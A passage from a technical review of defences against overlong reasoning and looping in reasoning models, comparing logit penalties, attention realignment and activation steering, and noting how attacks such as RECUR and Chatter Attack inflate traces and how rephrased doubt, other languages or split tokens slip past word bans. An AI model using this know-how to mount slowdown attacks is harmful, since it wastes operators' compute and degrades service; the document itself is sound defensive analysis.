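In this formula, $S$ is the set of switching tokens, $k$ is the number of tokens since the current approach began, and $\beta$ is the number of tokens the penalty lasts. All other logits stay the same. The researchers chose $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$. A penalty of 3 divides a token's odds by about 20, which would lower the probability of "Wait" from 0.51 to 0.05 in the example above. After 600 tokens on the same approach, the penalty no longer applies.

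On AIME 2024, the penalty reduced the full DeepSeek-R1's switching tokens from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, while a prompt to finish every idea only reduced them to 12.0. But QwQ-32B-Preview normally wrote a switching token about every 460 tokens on the same problems, so a 600-token penalty would cover much of its trace and behave almost like a constant one.

*SmartSwitch* (2025) objects that TIP discourages a change of approach even when the current one has become unpromising. This could also be a problem in a defence, because a model caught in useless checking may need a new approach to get out of it, and TIP would make that change less likely during the first 600 tokens.

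### Raising and lowering reflection in cycles

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CyclicReflex*, try to correct both too little reflection and too much. They borrow the idea from the training of neural networks, where alternating between large and small learning steps can work better than a constant step size. Their method adds an amount $a(t)$ to the logit of every reflection token, and this amount rises and falls in a triangular wave:

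$$a(t) = A\left|\,4\cdot\frac{(t - T/4) \bmod T}{T} - 2\,\right| - A$$

$A$ is the largest adjustment and $T$ is the length of a cycle in tokens. (The paper calls the cycle length $C$, but $C$ already means certainty here.) The adjustment starts at 0, rises to $+A$ a quarter of the way through the cycle, falls through 0 at the halfway point to $-A$ at three quarters, and returns to 0 at the end. With $A = 2$ and the three logits from the earlier example, the probability of "Wait" would swing between 0.88 and 0.12. With a cycle of 600 tokens, the method encourages reflection for 300 tokens and discourages it for the next 300.

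The formula uses only the position in the text, although Fan and colleagues call the method adaptive. A model gets the same adjustment at a given position whether it has just made a mistake or has checked the same sum ten times. Over a 16,000-token attack trace, the adjustment would go through almost 27 cycles and make "Wait" more likely for half the trace. The method wasn't designed to shorten traces, and it would be a poor defence against attacks that multiply their length.

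In the same paper, Fan and colleagues also report an advantage over TIP, but they probably tested a weaker form of it. Their formula for TIP ends the penalty at a fixed position in the trace, between 100 and 1,000 tokens, whereas the original penalty restarts with each new approach. Their measurements fit the shorter version, since TIP reduced the share of reflection tokens mainly in the first thousand tokens.

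### Removing only the hesitant "Wait"

A more selective rule uses the probability of "Wait". In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove checks that merely confirm a correct step. They had a small distilled DeepSeek-R1 solve 500 mathematics problems and used a larger language model to classify each reflection. The model tended to give the first word of a confirming check a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. At those points it often came close to continuing the solution instead.

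The rule sets the probability of "Wait" and "wait" to zero whenever it falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it would keep a "Wait" at 0.51 and remove one at 0.24. The two kinds of reflection overlap, so the rule also removes some useful checks. The labels are also imperfect, since the classifier agreed with human annotation in only 80.6% of cases.

This rule could work well on ordinary overthinking but badly against an attack. It doesn't apply when an attacker pushes the probability of "Wait" above the threshold, so it intervenes less as the attack gets stronger.

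### Access and extra computation

All five methods change logits, so the defender must either run the model or use a provider that lets customers adjust the logits of individual tokens. Huang and colleagues used vLLM, a popular program for serving open-weight models. None of the methods requires access to attention weights or other internal activations, but the defender needs the model's vocabulary to find the variants of each word.

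| Method | Intended to fix | When it changes logits | Extra work during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoWait | Overlong traces | At every token | Almost none |
| CGRS | Checks of an answer the model is already sure of | At random, more often when certainty is high | A tentative answer at every paragraph break |
| TIP | Abandoning an approach too early | For a set time after each new approach begins | Almost none |
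| CyclicReflex | Too little and too much reflection | Throughout, alternately up and down | Almost none |
| Liu and colleagues' rule | Checks that only confirm correct steps | When "Wait" has a low probability | Almost none |

Changing a few hundred logits takes very little time compared with running the model. The computation CGRS adds depends on how often the model starts a new paragraph. The software can reuse the stored computation for the existing text, so a probe adds only the answer phrase and the tentative answer. If paragraphs average 50 tokens and each probe takes 10, the probes add a fifth to the number of tokens processed, and a trace that is 30% shorter saves only 16% overall. During an attack in which certainty stays low, the probes add computation without shortening the trace.

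### Doubt in other words

All these methods share the main weakness of word lists, which is that a model can express doubt in other words. Liu and colleagues restarted generation four times from a point where their model consistently began a check. Two of the continuations contained "wait". The others began "Let me double-check" and "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake". Banning "Wait" at that point would have made the other openings more likely.

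Figures on how often models use particular words can overstate how much reflection a ban on those words would remove. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), "wait" accounts for about 97.2% of the reflections found in one model's outputs, but the detector searched for a list of keywords, so it could not have found doubt expressed in any other way.

Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because a model that needs to correct itself can still do so using other words. NoWait depends on the same flexibility to preserve useful checks. But this flexibility could also weaken a defence, because an attack that induces persistent doubt may lead the model to continue doubting in other words.

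### Lists that don't fit the model, the language or the task

Reflection words also differ between models. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the use of "wait" through the training of many open models and found that it usually comes from the training data. A 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 wrote "wait" 3.25 times per thousand tokens. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B wrote it only 0.2 times, but used "but" 98.3 times and "perhaps" 28.1 times. NoWait's list includes "but", though not "perhaps", so the ban would force this model to replace almost one token in ten. Other models reached high accuracy in mathematics through reinforcement learning and hardly ever wrote "wait", so banning it would barely affect them.

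Some expressions of doubt are longer than one token. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) counts "hold on", "think again" and "another thought" as signs of reflection. These phrases are easy to count in finished text but harder to prevent, because a ban acts on one token at a time. Blocking "on" everywhere would be impractical, so the software would have to block it only after "hold". Words that the vocabulary splits into pieces, such as "Altern" and "atively", can also escape the ban. An English list also misses "espera" in Spanish, "warte" in German and "等等" in Chinese, and an attacker can choose the language of the question.

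A longer list also blocks more ordinary uses, such as the "but" in "the first root is positive, but the second is negative". NoWait's list includes "any", a built-in function in Python, and "check", a keyword in the database language SQL. The published description doesn't limit the ban to the reasoning trace, so the ban could also damage the code or prose in the final answer. Restricting it to the trace would prevent this but miss some reflection. Huang and colleagues note that QwQ-32B often keeps reflecting after the marker that is supposed to end its trace.

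Fan and colleagues tested a list that grows during generation. If the most likely token is already on the list, and the second most likely is closer to it in logit than to the third, the software adds the second token. This added "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps", and accuracy stayed about the same as with a fixed list. But the rule could easily add the wrong words. Suppose "Wait" is on the list and has a logit of 2.0, while "So" has 1.5 and "Final" has 0.9. The rule would add "So", and a defence that suppressed the listed words would then block a word that leads to a conclusion.

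### Useful corrections begin with the same words

Even a perfect list of reflection words would not distinguish a necessary correction from a pointless one. Fan and colleagues show two traces for a problem about circular arrangements, in which the shorter trace is worse. Without TIP, the model wrote "Wait, no", reconsidered what happens when one seat is fixed, and reached the right answer using 32 reflection tokens. With TIP, it continued without that correction, used 11 reflection tokens and got the answer wrong. This is only one pair of traces, and the penalty may not have caused the whole difference.

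Kou and colleagues offer more systematic evidence that models produce reflection words in response to real errors. They gave versions of OLMo-3, an open model with published training stages, correct partial solutions and copies with one arithmetic error, then recorded whether a reflection word appeared within the next two sentences. During reinforcement learning, the words came to distinguish the faulty copies from the correct ones more reliably, but they also appeared more often when there was no error. Banning the words in a model trained this way would therefore suppress more false alarms, but it would also remove a more reliable response to real mistakes.

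## Reducing the influence of earlier text inside the model

A model penalised for using reflection words can still express doubt in other ways. Other defences change the computation that the model performs before it chooses a word. Some adjust attention weights, while others adjust activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for a token and passes to the next layer.

### Attention to "Wait"

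*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a reasoning model, R1-Llama-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a conventional instruction-tuned model of the same size. The researchers gave both models the sentence "Wait, let me double-check to ensure I haven't misread the problem" and recorded attention in layers 9 and 26, averaging over each layer's heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. In both layers, the reasoning model gave "Wait" a much larger share of attention than the conventional model did. Its pre-softmax attention scores for "double-check" were also higher. The researchers conclude that training made the reasoning model oversensitive to reflection words.

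One sentence is thin evidence for this. "Wait" is also its first word, and language models often give the start of a text a lot of attention regardless of its content. A stronger tendency to do this in the reasoning model would produce the same result. Putting "Wait" in the middle of the sentence, or another word at the start, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Ge and colleagues use the attention pattern to explain very frequent reflection. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 averaged 838 reflections per problem. With output limited to 32,768 tokens, that is at least one reflection every 39 tokens, and many of these traces had probably fallen into loops. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the average to 18. Ge and colleagues credit the prompt with reducing the oversensitivity, but they report no attention measurements taken with the prompt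 added.

The comparison also shows only a correlation, like Chatter Attack's finding about attention to the opening phrase. Heavy attention to "Wait" may cause more checking, or training may have increased both separately. A causal test has to reduce that attention, keep everything else the same and measure whether the model reflects less.

### How Attention Realignment works

RADAR switches on Attention Realignment when its classifier predicts excessive reflection or looping. From the next token until the reasoning ends, this intervention moves the model's attention towards the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found in normal traces.

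The method usually leaves most layers unchanged. Before deployment, the researchers average each layer's Prompt Attention Share (PAS) over the training traces and keep the layers with the highest values, nominally the top 30%, as candidates. During generation, the method changes a candidate layer only while its Cross-context Token Similarity (CTS) is below 0.5, meaning that the layer distributes attention over shared tokens very differently in the prompt and in the generated text. In a test with eight candidates, an average of 1.1 layers qualified at a threshold of 0.4 and 1.5 at a threshold of 0.6.

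The candidates lie near the middle of the model, for example layers 9 to 16 of the 32 in R1-Llama-8B. Zhang and colleagues varied the fraction of layers kept from 15% to 40% and found almost the same candidates from 25% upwards, which they take as evidence of robustness. But keeping 40% of 32 layers should give about 13 candidates, and their list for that setting has only eight. The software may have an unstated limit of about a quarter of the layers, which would explain much of this stability.

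The next step is to set a target for the prompt's share of attention. A fixed target wouldn't work, because this share tends to shrink as the trace grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore take the length-adjusted PAS of normal traces (PAS divided by the even share, $p/s$, for a prompt of $p$ tokens in a text of $s$) and fit it to a curve that depends on $p$ and on the number of generated tokens, $t$:

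$$\log\frac{\text{PAS}(s)}{p/s} \approx \theta_0 + \theta_1\log(t+1) + \theta_2[\log(t+1)]^2 + \theta_3\log p$$

The fit treats traces labelled as direct answering or effective reflection as normal. During generation, the software exponentiates the right-hand side and multiplies the result by $p/s$ to get the reference share. For a 100-token question and a 900-token trace, the even share is 10%. If the prompt gets four times its even share in normal traces of that length, the reference share is 40%.

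The paper's mix-up between the prompt and the generated text also affects its fitting formula, which divides by $t/s$ instead of $p/s$. As printed, the formula would make the reference in this example nine times too small.

The reference also seems to come from PAS averaged over all layers, but the method applies it to layers chosen for their high PAS. These layers may exceed the average even in a healthy trace, so after a false trigger the software could reduce attention to the question in layers that were working normally. A separate reference for each layer would avoid this.

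Finally, the software looks for tokens that attract too much attention in the generated text. For each token $v$ that also occurs in the prompt, it compares the two shares used in CTS: $q_G(v)$, within the generated text, and $q_P(v)$, within the prompt. If $q_G(v)$ is larger, the software reduces it to $q_P(v)$. It then distributes the freed attention among the other generated tokens by multiplying their weights by

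$$\gamma_{\text{rem}} = \frac{1-\sum_{v\in V_\downarrow} q_P(v)}{1-\sum_{v\in V_\downarrow} q_G(v)}$$

where $V_\downarrow$ is the set of tokens it has suppressed.

### An example with the token "19"

The RECUR prompt about bandages at a nurses' station asks for the starting stock and for an explanation of why 19 is wrong. The model's equations give 19, so the number appears in both the question and the trace. Suppose, using invented figures, that one layer gives the prompt 60% of its attention, compared with a reference of 40%, and that "19" gets 30% of the attention to the generated text but only 5% of the attention to the prompt. Suppose also that no other token is over-attended, and that the layer's CTS is low because several other shared tokens get much less attention in the trace than in the question.

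To lower the prompt's share from 0.6 to 0.4, the software multiplies the weights of all prompt tokens by 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The generated text's share rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a factor of 1.5. Within the generated text, the share of "19" falls from 0.30 to 0.05, and the software multiplies the other tokens' weights by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, so that the shares still add up to 1.

| Tokens | Share of all attention before | After | Combined factor |
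|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "19" in the prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Rest of the prompt | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| "19" in the generated text | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Rest of the generated text | 0.28 | 0.57 | 2.04 |

The repeated "19"s in the trace now get a quarter of their previous attention, while the rest of the trace gets about twice as much. Attention Realignment strengthens the trace's overall influence in this example, but would weaken it if the prompt's share started below the reference. This step should therefore work whether loops involve too much attention to the prompt or too little. The paper contradicts itself on which of these occurs.

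The formulas treat each layer as having a single set of attention weights, although each head has its own. If the software applied the layer's factors to every head, the weights within a head might no longer add up to 1. With the prompt factor of 0.67 and the generated-text factor of 1.5, a head with 90% of its attention on the prompt would have weights totalling 0.75. Zhang and colleagues don't specify how they handle this.

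### Why "Wait" can escape suppression

"Wait" occurs often in reasoning traces but rarely in questions. The paper defines $q_P$ and $q_G$ only for tokens that occur in both the question and the trace, and its overview diagram limits suppression to the same tokens. On this reading, Attention Realignment can't suppress a "Wait" that occurs only in the trace. The word would be treated as part of the rest of the generated text, so the attention it receives would double in the example above.

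Another sentence in the paper gives tokens a share of zero in any region where they don't occur. The narrower reading, in which this doesn't apply to suppression, is much more plausible. If it did apply, $q_P$ would be zero for every generated token missing from the question, including such a "Wait", and the software would remove all attention to those tokens. The model could then no longer attend to most of what it had worked out, including its own answer of £8 in the problem about pens.

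Attention Realignment corrects excessive attention to words from the question, rather than targeting a list of doubt words. It therefore suits RECUR, where the false claim is in the prompt, and loops that repeat part of the prompt. It is less suited to Chatter Attack, because the model writes the doubting phrase itself and the question may contain none of the same words.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, loops became less common on all five models, which is causal evidence that attention helps sustain them. The tests don't show which change was responsible, because they always combine the new prompt share with the suppression of repeated tokens and include no comparison with changes of the same size to randomly chosen tokens or layers.

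### Raising attention to an end-of-thinking token

Reasoning models normally write a special end-of-thinking token between the trace and the answer. A defender who detects useless checking could insert this token to make the model stop reasoning. However, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes keep reasoning in the answer section and later write a second end-of-thinking token.

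The experiments used two existing methods to decide where to stop the reasoning. DEER prompts the model for a tentative answer whenever it writes "Wait" and stops the reasoning if the model is confident enough. DynaSoR prompts for one every 256 tokens and stops after three matching answers in a row. Averaged over five sets of questions, QwQ-32B wrote a second end token in 33.9% of cases with DEER and 22.8% with DynaSoR. The rate was below 3% for Qwen3-14B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. No model wrote a second end token when it had ended its reasoning by itself.

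The text before the second end token looks like a continuation of the trace. On eight AIME 2024 problems where R1-Qwen-14B resumed its reasoning after DEER had stopped it, this text had a median length of 4,674 tokens, with 22 occurrences of "Wait". The answer that followed had a median length of 463 tokens and no "Wait". Stopping earlier made the problem more common. On MATH-500, R1-Qwen-14B wrote a second end token about 40% of the time when DEER had removed at least 90% of the trace.

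Koh and colleagues suspected that the model was paying too little attention to the inserted token. Their intervention, Exit-token Attention Biasing (EAB), adds a constant $b$ to that token's attention score before softmax, in every layer and head and for every token that follows. If the inserted token had an attention weight of $A$, its new weight is

$$A' = \frac{Ae^b}{1-A+Ae^b}$$

With $b=2$, a weight of 1% rises to 6.9%. With $b=4$, it rises to 36% and all other tokens together fall from 99% to 64%, so the old trace loses about a third of its weight. A logit penalty works the same way, except that it acts on the vocabulary and lowers a score.

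On R1-Qwen-14B after DEER, setting $b=4$ cut the share of answers with a second end token from 16.3% to 3.8% and the average length of the answering phase from 1,252 to 667 tokens. The effect on QwQ-32B was much smaller. With $b=2$, the share fell from 33.9% to 28.0%, and the answers hardly got shorter. QwQ-32B wrote a second end token in 60.3% of cases even when it was given an empty trace from the start, so Koh and colleagues think it learned this pattern in training.

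This experiment isolates the effect of attention better than the tests of Attention Realignment do, because each comparison starts from the same reasoning trace and the researchers also tried the bias on other tokens. These controls show that the choice of token matters. Raising attention to the start-of-thinking token, or to a token ten positions before the end token, had no clear benefit. Raising attention to the token immediately before the end token made the problem worse. Lowering attention to the end token itself often lengthened the answers.

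But the intervention may not be worth its complexity. Koh and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on the same R1-Qwen-14B traces:

| Change | Answers with a second end token | Mean length of answering phase, in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 16.3% | 1,252 | 73.3% |
| Attention bias, $b=4$ | 3.8% | 667 | 75.1% |
| Insert the end token twice | 4.4% | 761 | 73.3% |
| Add a phrase announcing the answer before the end token | 0.1% | 444 | 74.6% |
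| Ban the model from writing another end token | 0% | 2,189 | 69.4% |

The added phrase stopped the resumed reasoning more reliably than the attention bias did, and it required no access to the model's internals. Banning the token had the same weakness as banning reflection words, because the model kept reasoning without using it.

The resumed reasoning is also sometimes useful. R1-Qwen-14B wrote a second end token on 99 MATH-500 problems, and on these the attention bias lowered its accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. DEER had probably stopped some of the traces too early, and the extra reasoning made up for it. A defender who forces a model to stop therefore needs to choose the stopping point carefully. All these tests used ordinary questions, but an attack that keeps the model's tentative answers uncertain could prevent DEER from choosing a stopping point.

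### Steering away from reflection

Activation steering changes the hidden state, the list of numbers, often thousands long, that represents the current token in one layer. The usual method averages the hidden states from examples of each of two behaviours, then subtracts the first average from the second. Adding a positive multiple of this difference to the hidden state during generation makes the second behaviour more likely.

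Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used this method to reduce reflection. They ran each model on 1,000 mathematics problems and split the traces into paragraphs at blank lines. Keyword rules then sorted the paragraphs. One that began with "Wait" or contained a phrase such as "let me check" counted as reflection, and one that began with "Alternatively" or contained "another approach" counted as a transition to a new method. All other paragraphs counted as execution, or ordinary steps towards the solution. The steering vector is the mean hidden state for execution minus the mean for the other two types combined:

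$$S = \bar{h}_E - \bar{h}_{RT}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha S$$

Here $h$ is the current hidden state and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, which Chen and colleagues set to 1. Adding $S$ moves the state towards execution, which is the same as subtracting a reflection direction.

If a hidden state had only two numbers, the execution average might be (3, 1) and the reflection average (1, 2), so $S$ would be (2, −1). A state of (1.5, 1.8) is close to the reflection average. Adding $S$ moves it to (3.5, 0.8), close to the execution average.

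SEAL makes this change only at blank lines and in a single layer, the 20th in the two smaller models and the 55th in QwQ-32B-Preview. The state at a blank line determines how the next paragraph begins, so this is a sensible place to keep the model from starting a new check. The effect can last beyond the first word because later tokens attend to the altered position in the layers above.

Descriptions of SEAL differ on which blank line belongs to a paragraph. Chen and colleagues use the one before it, while *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), which applies SEAL to models with some of their weights removed, uses the one after it. The state before a reflective paragraph seems better suited to preventing reflection, because it shows that the model is about to reflect, whereas the state after the paragraph may show that the model has just finished.

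The best evidence for steering over word penalties is that steering also reduced rephrased doubt. When Chen and colleagues instead lowered the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", the models wrote more reflections and transitions using different words. However, the count may have relied on the phrase rules they used to sort paragraphs.

Chen and colleagues also steered a 7-billion-parameter distilled model to weaken execution, which lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.8% to 65.0%. Weakening reflection raised accuracy slightly. This suggests that the vector represents a real difference in how the model reasons, although pushing a hidden state in many other directions could also lower accuracy.

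SEAL's keyword rules are crude, but the vector doesn't seem to depend much on their details. When the researchers used only the opening words "Wait" and "Alternatively", their smallest model had the same accuracy on MATH-500, 78.0%, and wrote almost the same number of tokens. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that keywords also pick out unstable points that weaken the average, and proposes filtering these out and removing question-specific information from the vector. The paper's description of SEAL lists the reflection average before the execution average, the reverse of the order in Chen and colleagues' formula. If the execution average is subtracted from the reflection average, adding the vector with a positive strength would encourage reflection, so anyone who combines the two methods needs to check the sign.

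A more serious problem for a defence is that the vector, like a word list, discourages useful as well as useless reflection. SEAL also has no detector and steers every request at every blank line. An operator could leave SEAL off until a detector finds excessive reflection, but Chen and colleagues did not test it with a detector or against attacks. Like CGRS, SEAL would miss a loop that has no blank lines.

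### Steering a few numbers

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that shifting a group of activations changes helpful and harmful features together. They demonstrate this on yes-or-no questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older conventional model. Its accuracy was 70.5% without steering. An existing method that steered groups of activations raised it to 73.7%, while changing a single number in one attention head raised it to 74.5%.

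Their method, AUSteer, chooses the numbers from pairs of good and bad responses. For each position in the activations, it calculates $r^+$, the fraction of pairs in which the value is higher for the good response, and $r^-$, the fraction in which it is lower. It keeps the positions with the most consistent differences, at most 100 in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and multiplies each value $x$ by a factor:

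$$x' = \begin{cases} x(1+\alpha r^+) & \text{if } r^+ > r^- \\ x(1-\alpha r^-) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The change is larger for positions that more reliably separate good responses from bad ones. It also depends on the current value, whereas SEAL's shift is fixed.

Feng and colleagues tested AUSteer on common-sense questions, short mathematics problems and open-ended writing, but not on excessive reflection. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to compare with Attention Realignment, using 16 positions and a strength of 10. They compared the two only on R1-Llama-8B, where it left slightly fewer loops.

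A strength of 10 makes the changes very large. If a value is higher for the good response in 90% of pairs, AUSteer multiplies it by 10. If it is lower in 90% of pairs, AUSteer multiplies it by −8, which reverses its sign. Feng and colleagues say the scaling preserves the sign, but for values that tend to be lower for the good response, this is true only when $\alpha r^-$ is below 1. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which responses they used as good and bad examples, so it is unclear what behaviour the method was steering towards. The good ones may have been normal traces and the bad ones loops.

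Feng and colleagues found that promoting useful activations worked better than suppressing unhelpful ones. If this also holds for reasoning models, a defence might work better by encouraging the model to finish than by discouraging doubt.

### Access to the model and speed

Unlike changes to logits, interventions inside the model usually require modifying the serving software. They also differ in what the software has to measure while the model writes.

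| Method | What it changes | What the software needs during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Realignment | Attention weights in some middle layers | Attention weights, for both detection and correction |
| Attention bias on the end token | Attention to one token in every layer | The position of that token |
| SEAL | The hidden state in one layer | The positions of blank lines |
| AUSteer | Up to 100 activations | The current values of those activations |

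Attention weights are hard for a defence to obtain because fast software avoids storing them. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the full table of weights from every token to every other would have 268 million entries for each head in each layer. Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, combine the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum in one operation. To save memory and time, they process the text in small blocks and discard the weights as they go.

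RADAR needs only the weights for the latest token rather than the full table. Even so, a model with 48 layers of 40 heads would have about 31 million of these weights at the end of a 16,384-token text. To reduce the work, Zhang and colleagues record PAS and CTS only every 32 tokens and, once the intervention is active, update the choice of layers only every eight tokens.

The attention bias on the end token is simpler because the constant is known in advance. Koh and colleagues used a kernel from the xFormers library that can add a number to any attention score before softmax. Attention Realignment could apply its corrections in the same way, since adding a factor's logarithm to a score has the same effect as multiplying the weight by that factor and then rescaling the weights in each head to add up to 1. For the generated "19"s in the earlier example, the software would add −1.39. But it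 would first have to compute the original weights to find the right factors, so the selected layers would need roughly two passes.

vLLM doesn't support changes to attention at each step, so Koh and colleagues generated the reasoning traces with vLLM and then switched to the slower Hugging Face Transformers library for the answers. The following times are for R1-Qwen-14B on the science questions of GPQA, processed one at a time:

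| Software | Attention bias | Tokens per second | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| vLLM | No | 35.6 | 13.7 s |
| Modified Transformers | No | 9.4 | 61.2 s |
| Modified Transformers | Yes | 10.0 | 26.6 s |

The bias added almost no time, and the shorter answers saved more than half the time. But answers still took about twice as long as with unmodified vLLM. The difference would probably be larger in a busy service, because vLLM is designed to process many requests at once. The interventions also needed more memory, so Koh and colleagues ran R1-Qwen-14B on two graphics processors instead of one.

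Zhang and colleagues report no speed measurements for RADAR or Attention Realignment, a serious omission for a defence against slowdowns. They argue that changing only some layers limits the overhead, but the detector still has to monitor ordinary requests. If 1% of requests carried an attack that multiplied output by 31.5, Chatter Attack's largest effect, total output would grow by about 30%. A defence that removed all of this extra text but cut generation speed by more than about 23% on every request would slow the service more than the attack did.

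Activation steering avoids the problem with attention kernels because it changes numbers that the model passes between its components and doesn't need the attention weights. Chen and colleagues measured SEAL on 50 MATH-500 problems with the Transformers library. A 7-billion-parameter model's speed rose from 37.2 to 39.5 tokens per second, since shorter texts need less attention computation, and the mean time per problem fell from 94.6 to 63.5 seconds. These results show that the steering itself adds little computation. They don't show how it would perform in an optimised service, because Chen and colleagues didn't test it with vLLM.

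The design of newer models may further restrict defences based on attention. In Qwen3.6-27B, Zhang and colleagues' candidate layers are 11, 15, 19 and 23. They are four layers apart, probably because most of the model's layers use a mechanism that needs less compute and produces no ordinary attention weights. Attention Realignment can act only on layers that have these weights, whereas activation steering could in principle use any layer.

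## Choosing when to intervene and how strongly

An operator who installs one of these defences has to choose a trigger threshold, how often the detector runs, how strong the intervention is, which words or layers it changes, and when it switches off. Raising the threshold and weakening the intervention can both reduce harm to ordinary answers, but in different ways. A higher threshold leaves more requests untouched, whereas a weaker intervention changes the same requests less. RADAR and CGRS have these default settings:

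| Setting | RADAR with Attention Realignment | CGRS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger threshold | Probability of 0.5 for excessive reflection or looping | Certainty of 0.9 |
| Checks | At total lengths of 256, 512, 1,024 tokens and so on | At every paragraph break |
| Strength | Full correction to the reference pattern | A ban that applies more often as certainty rises |
| What it changes | Candidate layers with a CTS below 0.5 | Reflection tokens |
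| When it switches off | When the reasoning ends | When a later check finds certainty of 0.9 or less |

### RADAR's threshold sweep

Zhang and colleagues tested nine thresholds on the combined probability of RADAR's two harmful states, excessive reflection and looping. They scored each trace once, at its last checkpoint, as harmful or benign. Five of the nine thresholds gave these accuracies:

| Threshold | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash | Average |
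|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 66.2% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 68.4% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 91.3% | 75.3% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 77.5% | 85.1% |
| 0.7 | 92.0% | 79.3% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 81.8% | 87.4% |
| 0.8 | 92.7% | 82.2% | 93.1% | 86.5% | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| 0.9 | 93.5% | 82.2% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 87.3% | 88.4% |

The average rises throughout, but the best threshold differs by model. Qwen3.6-27B did best at 0.6, with 92.0%, and lost more than five points by 0.8. Using 0.7 for every model gives an average within 2.2 points of what each model's best threshold would give.

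Scoring at the last checkpoint favours high thresholds. By then a successful attack has usually produced a long trace and the classifier is confident, so a strict threshold misses few attacks. A live defence has to act much earlier, when the classifier is less confident.

The sweep also seems to use different data from the four-state results. RADAR predicts a state only if that state's probability exceeds 0.5, so every correct four-state prediction also correctly classifies the trace as harmful or benign. On the same traces, harmful-or-benign accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 should therefore be at least as high as four-state accuracy. For GLM-4.7-Flash, however, it was 77.5%, compared with 93.8% for the four states. Relabelling the failed RECUR attacks as benign would explain only part of the gap. The sweep's percentages fit 275 traces per model, while the earlier figures for GLM-4.7-Flash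 fit 225.

The sweep adds up the probabilities of the harmful states, but the live defence intervenes only if the most likely state is harmful and that state's probability alone exceeds the threshold. Suppose the classifier gives excessive reflection and looping 0.3 each, and the two benign states 0.2 each. With a threshold of 0.5, the sweep flags the trace because the harmful states add up to 0.6, but the live defence doesn't intervene. The sweep therefore doesn't measure how accurate the live defence is at any threshold. The combined probability seems the better rule, since both harmful states trigger the same correction.

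### Detection delay

A higher threshold also means a later trigger. For successful attacks, Zhang and colleagues recorded the average position, in generated tokens, at which repetition began and at which the combined probability first reached each threshold:

| Attack | Repetition begins | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RECUR | 994 | 75 | 267 | 1,052 | 1,911 |
| LoopLLM | 2,141 | 997 | 1,269 | 1,677 | 2,461 |
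| Missing premises | 4,447 | 450 | 735 | 1,004 | 1,599 |

On RECUR, a threshold of 0.8 is too high to catch the average attack before repetition starts. On questions with missing premises, even a threshold of 0.9 leaves a margin of more than 2,800 tokens. Zhang and colleagues recommend thresholds of 0.5 or below for early detection, although their accuracy sweep supports higher thresholds.

The detector's schedule adds to these delays. With a 100-token prompt, if a trace crosses the threshold at its 75th token, the next check comes when the total length reaches 256, at the 156th generated token. If it crosses at token 1,052, just after the check at 1,024, the next check is at 2,048, or generated token 1,948. By then the average RECUR attack has been repeating itself for over 900 tokens. The live rule may take longer, because one harmful state has to reach the threshold by itself.

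But 1,948 tokens is only 12% of a 16,384-token limit. A late trigger could still save most of the tokens if the correction can break a loop that has already formed. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare early and late triggers, so it isn't clear that early detection is worth the extra false triggers.

### How many layers the correction changes

Attention Realignment has no separate strength setting. In each layer it selects, it moves attention all the way to the reference pattern. An operator could weaken the correction by raising each correction factor to a power between 0 and 1 and rescaling the weights. With a power of 0.5, for example, a factor of 0.25 would become 0.5. Zhang and colleagues tested only the full correction.

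They did vary the CTS threshold that decides which candidate layers qualify. Even at 0.7, the highest value they tried, an average of only 1.8 of eight layers qualified. The medians were lower: 0.02 at a threshold of 0.4 and 0.51 at 0.7. With a median of 0.02, the software changed at most about one layer every 48 tokens in half the traces, so the defence can be switched on and do almost nothing. The eight layers in this test, 11 to 18, also don't match the published candidates for any of the five models.

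In their other sweep, Zhang and colleagues varied the fraction of layers kept as candidates. They note that increasing the fraction never removed a layer, but that is inevitable when the software takes the top of a fixed ranking. They don't report loop rates or accuracy for either sweep, so the results don't help an operator choose the most effective setting.

### Switching off

Because RADAR's correction stays available until the reasoning ends, a false trigger at 256 tokens can affect thousands of later tokens. One remedy is to add a lower threshold for switching the defence off, such as 0.3 if it switches on at 0.7. The gap would stop the defence from repeatedly switching on and off around a single value.

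Attention Realignment is hard to switch off at the right time because it alters the attention weights that its classifier reads. The harmful probability might fall because the reasoning has recovered, or only because the intervention has made the attention look normal. The classifier would probably need training on corrected traces to tell the difference. CGRS is easier to switch off because it measures the model's certainty about a tentative answer, and its ban on reflection words doesn't directly alter that measurement.

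### CGRS's threshold and strength

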